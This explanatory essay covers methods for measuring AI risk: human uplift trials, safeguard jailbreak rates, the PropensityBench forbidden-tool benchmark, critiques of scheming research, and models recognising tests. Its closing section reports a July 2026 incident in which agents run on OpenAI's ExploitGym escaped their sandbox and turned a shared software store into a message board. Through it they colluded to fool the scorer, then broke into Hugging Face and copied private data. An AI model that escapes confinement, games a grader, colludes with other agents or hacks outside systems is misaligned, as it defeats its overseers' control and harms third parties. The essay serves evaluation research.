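So the result describes what a model can do in a particular harness when nobody is trying to stop it, and doesn't measure the risk of the product on sale. A criminal who pays for the product gets the version with safeguards, and would need it to help with many hours of an attack without the company noticing. The network he attacked would usually have people looking after it. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Without that measurement and a baseline success rate to subtract, nobody can calculate extra harm from the test.

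The result isn't an upper limit on the danger either. Zorz reports AISI's view that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could each improve on it. Zero Energy was also small, with no real users and none of the old, forgotten equipment that accumulates in most organisations and may make an attacker's job easier.

Of these differences, the absence of defenders may matter most. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside evaluation, the model averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for the older model, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The newer model was better at breaking in but barely better at avoiding detection, a weakness that matters less in a test where nobody responds to alarms.

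### Measuring uplift in people

Capability tests don't show what a person could do with the model's help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for studying misuse: automated tests, red teaming by experts, and human uplift trials. The trials measure marginal uplift most directly. Researchers randomly assign people to a group with the AI or a group without it, give both groups the same task, and compare the results.

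*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

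Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62.

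This result doesn't justify entering zero uplift in the formula. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models are also well out of date. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, which a real attacker would find hard. Their success rates, though low, may therefore be higher than they would be outside the trial.

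Trials on paper or at a computer have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. CSIS mentions a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. A person can copy a good answer from a screen, but laboratory work still depends on their own manual skill and observation. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

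The trial therefore has to resemble the misuse it is meant to measure. A computer-based trial may be a good guide to fraud or hacking, where the attacker does most of the work on a computer, but it probably overstates uplift when the harm requires a laboratory.

The choice of participants also matters. In Zhang's trial, models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were assisting, so the novices were evidently not getting all they could from the models. More practised users might do better, but the laboratory trial gives only weak support for this, because the people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells than the rest.

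A trial can also miss uplift if it tests the wrong kind of help. Gupta and colleagues therefore used three groups. One planned an attack without the model, one used it from the start, and one made a plan without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let them distinguish help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Someone who has already done most of the work may need only help in improving the plan.

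### Testing the safeguards

In the invented example, the 5% and the 1% come from an uplift trial run with the safeguards off. The evaluator still has to find out how many attackers the safeguards would stop.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, sorts current practice into five kinds of safeguard on three levels. On the first level, developers change the model by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or training the model further afterwards, for instance to refuse harmful requests. On the second, they control deployment by monitoring use and restricting access. GovAI puts the fifth safeguard, testing before release, on a third level, governance, because the results inform the conditions of the release and the design of the other safeguards.

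The public usually can't tell which layer of a system is stopping misuse. In the testing that Axios describes, one version of GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the cyber guardrails that OpenAI puts around the model. It responded to 2% of the advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary version. In that test, nearly all the refusals seem to have come from the model itself. This counts somewhat against the view that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, although the guardrails might catch more when somebody is trying to deceive the model.

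Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes failure rates for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, with results for 54 models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for harmful capabilities, tries attacks designed to get forbidden help and reports the chance that one attempt breaks through. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Its reports from November 2026 include these figures:

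| Model | Chemical misuse: breaks per attempt | Biological misuse: breaks per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, so putting such a number straight into the formula can understate the share of attackers who get help. In the invented example, the safeguards stopped 90% of criminal attempts. Suppose instead that they stop 90% of individual requests and that each attacker makes ten. If each request independently has a one in ten chance of success, about 65% of the attackers eventually get help, and the 4 extra successes become 26. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

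However, real attempts aren't independent, and real attackers aren't equally good. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, managed even one. If everyone had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages, with the same 2.8% chance each time, almost everyone would have succeeded. The people who did succeed may have been more skilful, or may have sent most of the messages.

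If skill was the reason, the average failure rate can understate the risk, because the people who get past safeguards may also be the ones who can do most with the help. Suppose skilled criminals make 100 of the 1,000 attempts in the example, and account for 5 of the 10 successes without AI and 20 of the 50 with the unguarded model. If the safeguards stop everyone except them, the system still blocks 90% of attempts, but AI adds 15 successes instead of 4.

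Developers also run their own tests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates can't meaningfully be compared with Gray Swan's, because the tests cover different subjects and each rate depends on how hard the chosen attacks were. The improvement between two models on the same set of attacks is more informative. OpenAI also does regression testing, in which it tries old jailbreaks on the new model. This catches old faults that return but can't find new ones.

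How well layers of safeguards work together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If a filter and an account monitor each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, only 1% get through both. If both miss the same attacks, 10% still do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes early efforts to turn safeguard tests into estimates of the remaining risk that account for how the controls perform in combination. Testing each layer separately can't measure that combined performance, so somebody has to attack the whole system.

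The result of a misuse test applies only to one kind of customer. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more cyber requests from accounts it considers risky, so a red team with an ordinary account would be testing a different configuration from the one those accounts get. Approved defenders who use GPT-5.6-Cyber get far fewer refusals. For them the main safeguard is the vetting, so a useful test would check whether an impostor could pass it.

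An evaluator should also count the honest requests that the safeguards block, such as the marketer's emails in the phishing example, because a product that refuses everything would score perfectly on a test that counted only breaks.

### Watching real use after release

Monitoring after release can replace some of the guesses with evidence. *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, discusses Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report. The report documents what Anthropic considers the most notable and novel threat activity it has found on its services, including several cases in which researchers tried to use its models for biological work that could have harmful applications. Anthropic wrote that it disrupted the activity in each case, strengthened its defences, and shared information with the authorities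 and other companies where appropriate.

Such reports show that the probability of attempt isn't zero, and they reveal methods that a red team might not have thought of. They are much less useful for estimating how many people try. A company can count only the attempts it detects, and it may miss the ones that matter most. If it reports twice as many cases next year, more people may be trying, or its monitoring may have improved. Outsiders also can't calculate a failure rate from a selection of notable cases, because they don't know the total number of attempts.

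It is also not always clear whether a detected case is misuse. Anthropic says that beneficial and harmful uses of biological capabilities are often difficult to tell apart, so some of the researchers in its cases may have had no bad intentions. To count misuse cases properly, investigators would need to find out who each person was and what they did next, which usually happens outside the company's systems.

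Evaluators could learn more from monitoring by planting test cases in it. If a red team secretly makes 100 attempts on the live service and the monitors notice 60, the company can estimate that it misses roughly 40% of attempts. The estimate holds only while real attackers behave like the red team and the product stays the same. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced systems require recurring evaluations and a reassessment whenever a model's performance changes materially.

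## How a propensity test works and what it measures

A misuse test needs an attacker, or at least somebody playing one. In a propensity test, nobody asks for harm. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the system an ordinary job, in a situation where a harmful shortcut is available but the system can decline it.
2. Vary the pressure to take it, for instance by bringing a deadline closer.
3. Run the situation many times, because a model can respond differently each time.
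4. Count how often the system takes the shortcut.

A propensity test measures how often a model behaves in a particular way under stated conditions. For example, an evaluator might report that an agent deleted an audit log in 12 of 400 runs when it had an hour left to finish its task, and in 1 of 400 when it had a week.

### Why evaluators don't just ask

Describing a situation to the model and asking what it would do takes much less work than putting the model in that situation, and many published safety tests work this way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers poorly predict what an agent built on the same model will do.

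They give the example of a model at an AI company that learns it will be replaced tomorrow. In a questionnaire, the model reads that it will be replaced and that it has access to the company's files, then answers whether it will secretly copy itself. An agent actually working at the company would instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about an upgrade, and a file of instructions for updating models. Nobody would point out that the email concerned the agent or that copying was possible. The agent could also do anything its tools allowed, rather than just answer yes or no, and each action would change what it saw next.

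Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence as preliminary and the question as still open. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *PropensityBench*, which tested twelve models. When asked whether they were allowed to use a certain harmful tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios. When given the tool and a reason to use it, they used it in 10.5% to 79.0% of scenarios, depending on the model. This shows that a model can state a rule correctly and then break it, but it doesn't directly test the models' self-predictions, because they were asked what they were allowed to do rather than what they would do.

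### A forbidden tool and twelve messages

PropensityBench covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself, acquiring resources or resisting interference. Its threat model treats the agent as the threat actor, and supporters of the tool framing object to this. The threat model assumes that the agent is trying to finish its task and may treat finishing as more important than following a rule, but it doesn't assume malice.

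Each benchmark scenario gives the agent a job and two tools that would complete it. One tool is safe. The other is harmful, and the agent's instructions forbid using it and describe the damage it would do. Both tools are simulated, so using them does no real harm. The simulation also lets the benchmark separate propensity from capability, because a model doesn't need to know how to make a toxin to show whether it would use a tool that makes one.

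The agent collects the information it needs and calls the safe tool, which always returns an error attributed to the background software and not to anything the agent did. If the agent hasn't used the harmful tool after 12 turns, or if it gives up, it receives a message pressing it to finish. There are 12 of these messages, each more insistent than the last. They start as automated notifications and later come from senior executives and board members. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or there are no messages left.

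All the messages in a run apply the same kind of pressure. Sehwag and colleagues used six kinds: lack of time, financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to replace or restrict the agent, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. They paired each kind with each of 979 scenarios, for a total of 5,874 tests. Language models wrote the scenarios, and 54 human reviewers checked them for realism and coherence.

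The score is the percentage of tests in which the agent used the harmful tool at any point, averaged so that each domain counts equally. In the last column of the table, the harmful tool has a harmless-sounding name, but its function and the warning against it are unchanged.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, innocent tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
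| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
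| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly useful for what they show about testing. An evaluator who tested only without pressure would have rated Gemini 2.0 Flash about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4. The scores also depended on tool names. Giving harmful tools milder names raised o4-mini's overall score almost fourfold. In one scenario, for example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". Some models had apparently learned to avoid alarming words more than the actions those words described.

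Scores also varied by domain. Under full pressure the average was 34.1% in biosecurity and 55.5% in cybersecurity, so a single figure for a model's safety can hide large differences.

The rise under pressure could come partly from repetition. An agent under full pressure receives the original task and twelve messages, so it has thirteen opportunities to use the harmful tool, while an agent without pressure has one. If an agent had a 5% chance of using the tool at each stage, however urgent the message, it would use the tool in about 49% of thirteen-stage runs. A comparison with twelve neutral reminders ("the task is still open") would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of repetition. Sehwag and colleagues found that some models made more than 90% of their harmful calls immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect, but neutral reminders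 might have had some effect as well.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They concluded that propensity is largely decoupled from general capability. They describe the correlation as between capability and propensity in one place and between capability and safety in another. These are opposites, but at 0.10 the direction hardly matters. With only twelve models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both had high ratings, and one used the harmful tool more than six times as often as the other. So evaluators can't work out a model's propensities from its capability scores, even if the two turn out to be moderately related.

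### From a count to a scale

A score of this kind depends on the mix of scenarios. If the researchers added a thousand easy ones, every model would look safer without having changed. Exams have the same problem, and psychologists deal with it using item response theory, which estimates a person's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. A common version gives the chance of success on one question as:

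> P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it always rises with ability.

More of a propensity doesn't always help, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

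> P = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the propensity. The first σ falls towards zero when the propensity is too weak for the task, and the second does so when it is too strong. A scales the curve to peak at 1 in the middle of the band. The slope a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, keeps the chance of success near 50% at either limit even when the band is narrow.

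For example, in the earlier choice between a certain $10 and two gambles, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the limits at −3 and 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk. With a = 1, a system at −1 is certain to choose well. A system at 1 has about a 54% chance of choosing well, and a system at 3, which nearly always takes the certain $10, has about a 4% chance.

Both limits are necessary because questions differ in how much bias they tolerate. Suppose a system that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. Even a slight preference can make it choose wrong if the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, but only a strong preference will if the blue pot holds $200. An unbiased system should get both questions right, so a narrow band shouldn't lower the peak.

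If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability, so the same model can describe both capability and propensity. For a tendency such as using forbidden tools, where less is always better, an evaluator could drop the lower limit instead.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four propensities: preference for red or blue, aversion to risk, introversion or extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. A language model used written rubrics to set the limits for about 250 questions on each propensity, and the researchers then calculated the θ that best fitted a model's answers. To check the method, they told models to lean in either direction at seven different strengths. In most cases the measured propensity had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed one,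 although for one model's introversion scores the correlation was only 0.12. This is a fair check of the method, but a leaning that a model has been told to show is easier to detect than one that nobody intended.

The more important test was whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. The researchers took 360 questions. For half of them, the accompanying text didn't contain the answer, and a good response admitted this. They trained a program to predict which questions each model would get right. They scored its predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For models with no deliberate bias, the average AUROC was 0.673 when the program used the capabilities each question demanded, and 0.693 when it also used all four propensities.

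On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was 0.0015 when the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, which could easily be chance. On benchmarks the program hadn't seen, the gain was 0.019, which was statistically significant. So the extra information helps most on unfamiliar tasks, where evaluators most need it, but even there it helps only a little. None of the four propensities is dangerous in itself. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents doing long tasks, but they haven't tested this yet. Until someone does, evaluators of harmful behaviour will have to rely mainly on counts.

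### What a clean result supports

If an agent never takes the harmful shortcut in 3,000 test runs, the true rate at which it does so might be zero, or it might be too low to show up in that many runs.

If the agent takes the shortcut with probability p, the chance of a clean run is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance at 5%:

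> (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If customers run the agent a million times a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 harmful events a day. The evaluator would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the limit to one a day.

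The calculation assumes the runs are independent, and they often aren't. An evaluator might reach 3,000 runs by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the repeats add little, and the evidence is closer to 30 runs than to 3,000. The upper limit is then about 10%.

The test also has to resemble real use, because the limit applies only to the configuration tested, however many runs there were.

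A bad result also needs careful interpretation, because the test situation may be rare in real use. In PropensityBench, the safe tool never works, which is unusual in an office. The expected number of harmful actions is the number of tasks, times the share of tasks in which the situation arises, times the rate at which the agent takes the harmful option in that situation. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a day and takes the harmful option in 10% of such situations. If the situation arises in one of every 10,000 tasks, the agent would take the harmful option about 10 times a day. If it arises in one of every 100, the figure is about 1,000. A propensity test measures only the rate within the situation, so the evaluator has to get the other two numbers from records of real use.

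Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes propensity tests the company ran before releasing a coding model with open weights. One tested whether the model would contradict what it knew when a user's request pushed it to. On 1,000 scenarios, the model's final answers were honest 44.8% of the time (±3.0 percentage points), compared with 87.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although a different system prompt raised Meta's figure by 12 points. Meta also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction and found nothing concerning, but it left those results out because it considered the research too immature to interpret. Without knowing how sensitive the tests were, readers could not have judged how much reassurance the results offered.

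### Lessons from ape language research

The most thorough criticism of this kind of testing comes from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does a lot of it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want, and compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

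Those attempts looked successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and Nim's longer "sentences" were mostly repeated demands for food. Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming is at risk of similar mistakes, and make four criticisms of it.

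An anecdote shows that a model did something once, but not how often it does so or how much help it needed. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the model hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and told the worker it was blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't browse the web itself. People who cite this story as evidence that AI systems deceive of their own accord seldom mention the researcher's help.

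Some propensity studies lack controls. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept this as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, though they might also just be bad moves. In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. This shows that models can underperform on purpose, but any model that follows instructions would be expected to do the same.

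Many experiments give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut itself down. If the model sometimes keeps working, the result sounds sinister. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Wavering between the two desserts would be the same behaviour, but it wouldn't seem sinister. Without a theory of what separates scheming from confusion or obedience, researchers can't tell which of them an experiment has found.

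Some papers describe models in terms of beliefs and goals, for example as "pretending" or as "willing" to cause harm. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show that the actor would hurt anyone offstage.

PropensityBench, which came out a few months later, does well on some of these points. It reports counts over thousands of tests instead of a few memorable transcripts, includes a condition without pressure, and changes the tool's name while keeping its function the same. Its instructions also forbid the harmful tool, so an agent that uses it isn't simply obeying an order to do harm. But the dessert objection still partly applies. When a board member demands a result and the only working tool is forbidden, the agent can't follow both instructions, and we can't tell from the score whether it understood the danger and went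 ahead or just gave more weight to the latest message. The difference matters less to a company deciding whether to deploy the agent than to someone trying to fix the problem or predict what the agent will do in a different situation.

### Replies to the criticism

Some researchers who build such scenarios accept most of the criticism when the purpose is to measure a propensity. Instructions can easily make a model show almost any tendency, so a rate without a control condition is nearly worthless. But they point out that experiments can have other purposes. For example, one clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model could carry out a complicated deception, provided that it is too elaborate to be an accident.

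A third purpose is to test a developer's claim that its model always follows certain rules. A single documented failure refutes such a claim, so no control group is needed. This justifies publishing an artificial scenario in which a model blackmails an employee, as long as the researchers make clear that they went looking for a failure. But few developers claim that their models never misbehave, and a single failure does not show whether it will happen every day or once in a century. Summerfield and colleagues make a related point with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. One bad call could be a mistake or part of a habit of cheating, and only a record of many calls can show which.

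Mayne argues in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* that showing something is possible identifies a threat to consider. Measurements of propensity, combined with the harm each event would do, show how serious the threat is, so funders and researchers can divide their limited time and money sensibly. A test that counts obedience as malice will draw resources away from more serious problems.

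Mayne also considers the argument that frightening demonstrations do more good than harm because they bring money and people into the field. He thinks they probably do bring in more resources than they misdirect. But he adds that the field will lose credibility if people later find that it exaggerated, and that unreliable tests make progress hard to measure. If a bad test shows 40% this year and 20% next year, nobody can be sure the model has improved.

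A better argument for publishing quickly is that models change every few months, so a study with every possible control might come out after the model it tested is no longer in use. Summerfield and colleagues accept this and agree that researchers should sometimes publish early, but they think researchers now put too much weight on speed.

The dispute about language is harder to settle. Deceiving someone means making them believe something you don't believe yourself, so researchers can hardly study deception without talking about beliefs. Defenders of such language add that a model can play a character whose beliefs and aims are worth describing, and that the character customers usually meet is the helpful assistant. This answers the comparison with an actor fairly well, because a company that hires an actor to play the same part all day has good reason to study the part. Evaluators can usually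 avoid the problem when they report a rate. Readers can understand "The agent used the forbidden tool in 46% of scenarios" whether or not they think the agent has goals.

### Is there anything to measure?

Summerfield and colleagues write that they want better methods because they take the risks seriously, and they recommend measuring systematically how common harmful behaviour is. People who regard AI as a tool sometimes take criticism like theirs to show that propensity tests are pointless, on the grounds that models have no goals and so no tendencies to find. The paper doesn't say this, and it doesn't follow from the criticism, because a tendency can exist even if tests measure it badly.

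A model, like a faulty syringe pump, can have a harmful tendency without having goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to find its way to a target square in a small maze, one step at a time. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it always collected the key. In others there was no door, but the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A tester can count these behaviours without a theory of the model's mind, and the same tendency could matter if the object were a password.

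The same study suggests that researchers can also investigate goals, at least in a simple setting. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected the mazes and found no significant change in performance, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to incidental details of the layout. They also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the model's position and the target, as well as some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with that map.

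They did this partly because behaviour alone can mislead. An agent that fails to reach the target may have been aiming for it but unable to find the way. An agent with a harmful aim might behave well for as long as that serves the aim. A maze is very different from an office, and finding a map inside a model is much easier than finding an intention to deceive. Still, the experiment is evidence against the claim that talk of an AI system's goals can only be figurative.

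### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each, which would undermine all of these counts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell the two apart. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and long coding sessions. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally.

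All twelve models scored well above chance. Their AUROC scores, which measure the probability of ranking a random test above a random piece of real use, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each family of closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest, so later models are probably even better.

A set of questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, so Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each. About 11% of the variation in the answers came from which model had written the replies in a transcript. Transcripts with replies by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. A careless study could therefore end up measuring whether models recognise one another's style.

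These scores show what models can do when asked, but not that a model in the middle of a task considers whether it is being tested, or acts on the answer. Summerfield and colleagues had raised this objection to an earlier study, arguing that sorting transcripts correctly is different from knowing that one is being tested. Li and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling what they measure a capability and leaving to later work the question of whether models have a propensity to use it.

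They also cite evidence suggesting that the ability to recognise tests does affect behaviour. In one set of scheming tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in up to a third of runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures may understate how often models recognise tests, because a model can do so without writing it down. Several teams have also found that strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour.

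The bias can go in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. (On capability tests, it might also deliberately underperform or cheat, a problem that AISI has studied.) Both high and low scores on a test like PropensityBench are therefore uncertain. It is not very lifelike for the same office tool to fail every time while increasingly senior people send messages, and a model that noticed this might treat the harmful tool as part of a game.

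A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 600 of 3,000 clean runs are evidence of its behaviour in real use. The upper limit on the rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, or up to 5,000 events a day at a million runs a day. If the model recognises every test, clean runs provide no evidence about real use, however many there are. Evaluators can build scenarios from records of real work and check how easily models recognise them. Li and colleagues designed their software to score individual tests as well as models, so an evaluator could publish how easily a test is recognised alongside the rate it produced.

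## What misuse testing misses when the model acts on its own

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, to help it decide what safeguards they needed. During the tests, without being told to, agents running on those models escaped the environment where OpenAI had confined them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20, a week after the attack ended.

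### What the test was meant to measure

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into software through a specific flaw and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the classifiers that stop its products from helping with dangerous cyber work. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

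With these safeguards off, OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and OpenAI's other systems. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal store. Many agents shared that store, and they used it to get out of the sandbox.

### What the agents did

Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and an agent that couldn't finish its task in the permitted way often looked for another way to pass. On July 8, some agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other in the software store, which became a message board.

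Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research. They estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board by July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

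Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

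The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, because agents were looking for records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. By July 9 they had reached the internet through a flaw in the store, and on July 10 one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed online. On July 11, agents got into the company's systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access in several. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

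OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the store, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weakness, rebuilt the store and resumed cyber tests on July 7.

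That repair fixed the flaw the agents had used, but within two days they had found another. According to OpenAI, the incident response leaders hadn't realised that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. After Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

### The impossible tasks

OpenAI later found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because an agent with a solvable task can finish and stop, so it spends less time working. OpenAI also found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it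 was to probe the sandbox and join the board.

PropensityBench creates this situation deliberately by giving agents a safe tool that never works and a forbidden one that does. ExploitGym created it by accident, with a real company's network as the forbidden option.

The incident also shows why evaluators need to separate how often a situation arises from what agents do in it. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, but of the 533 active on it around the time of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The models would have looked fairly safe in an average over all the agents and very dangerous in a test that put every agent in front of the board.

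The agents' written reasoning gives some idea of why they joined. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected its findings to help everyone on the board, and were generally inclined to help other agents. Some even ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. For instance, agents near the end of their budgets rigged their submissions to send information about the scorer back to the board, although they would no longer be running when it arrived.

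### Where the two accounts differ

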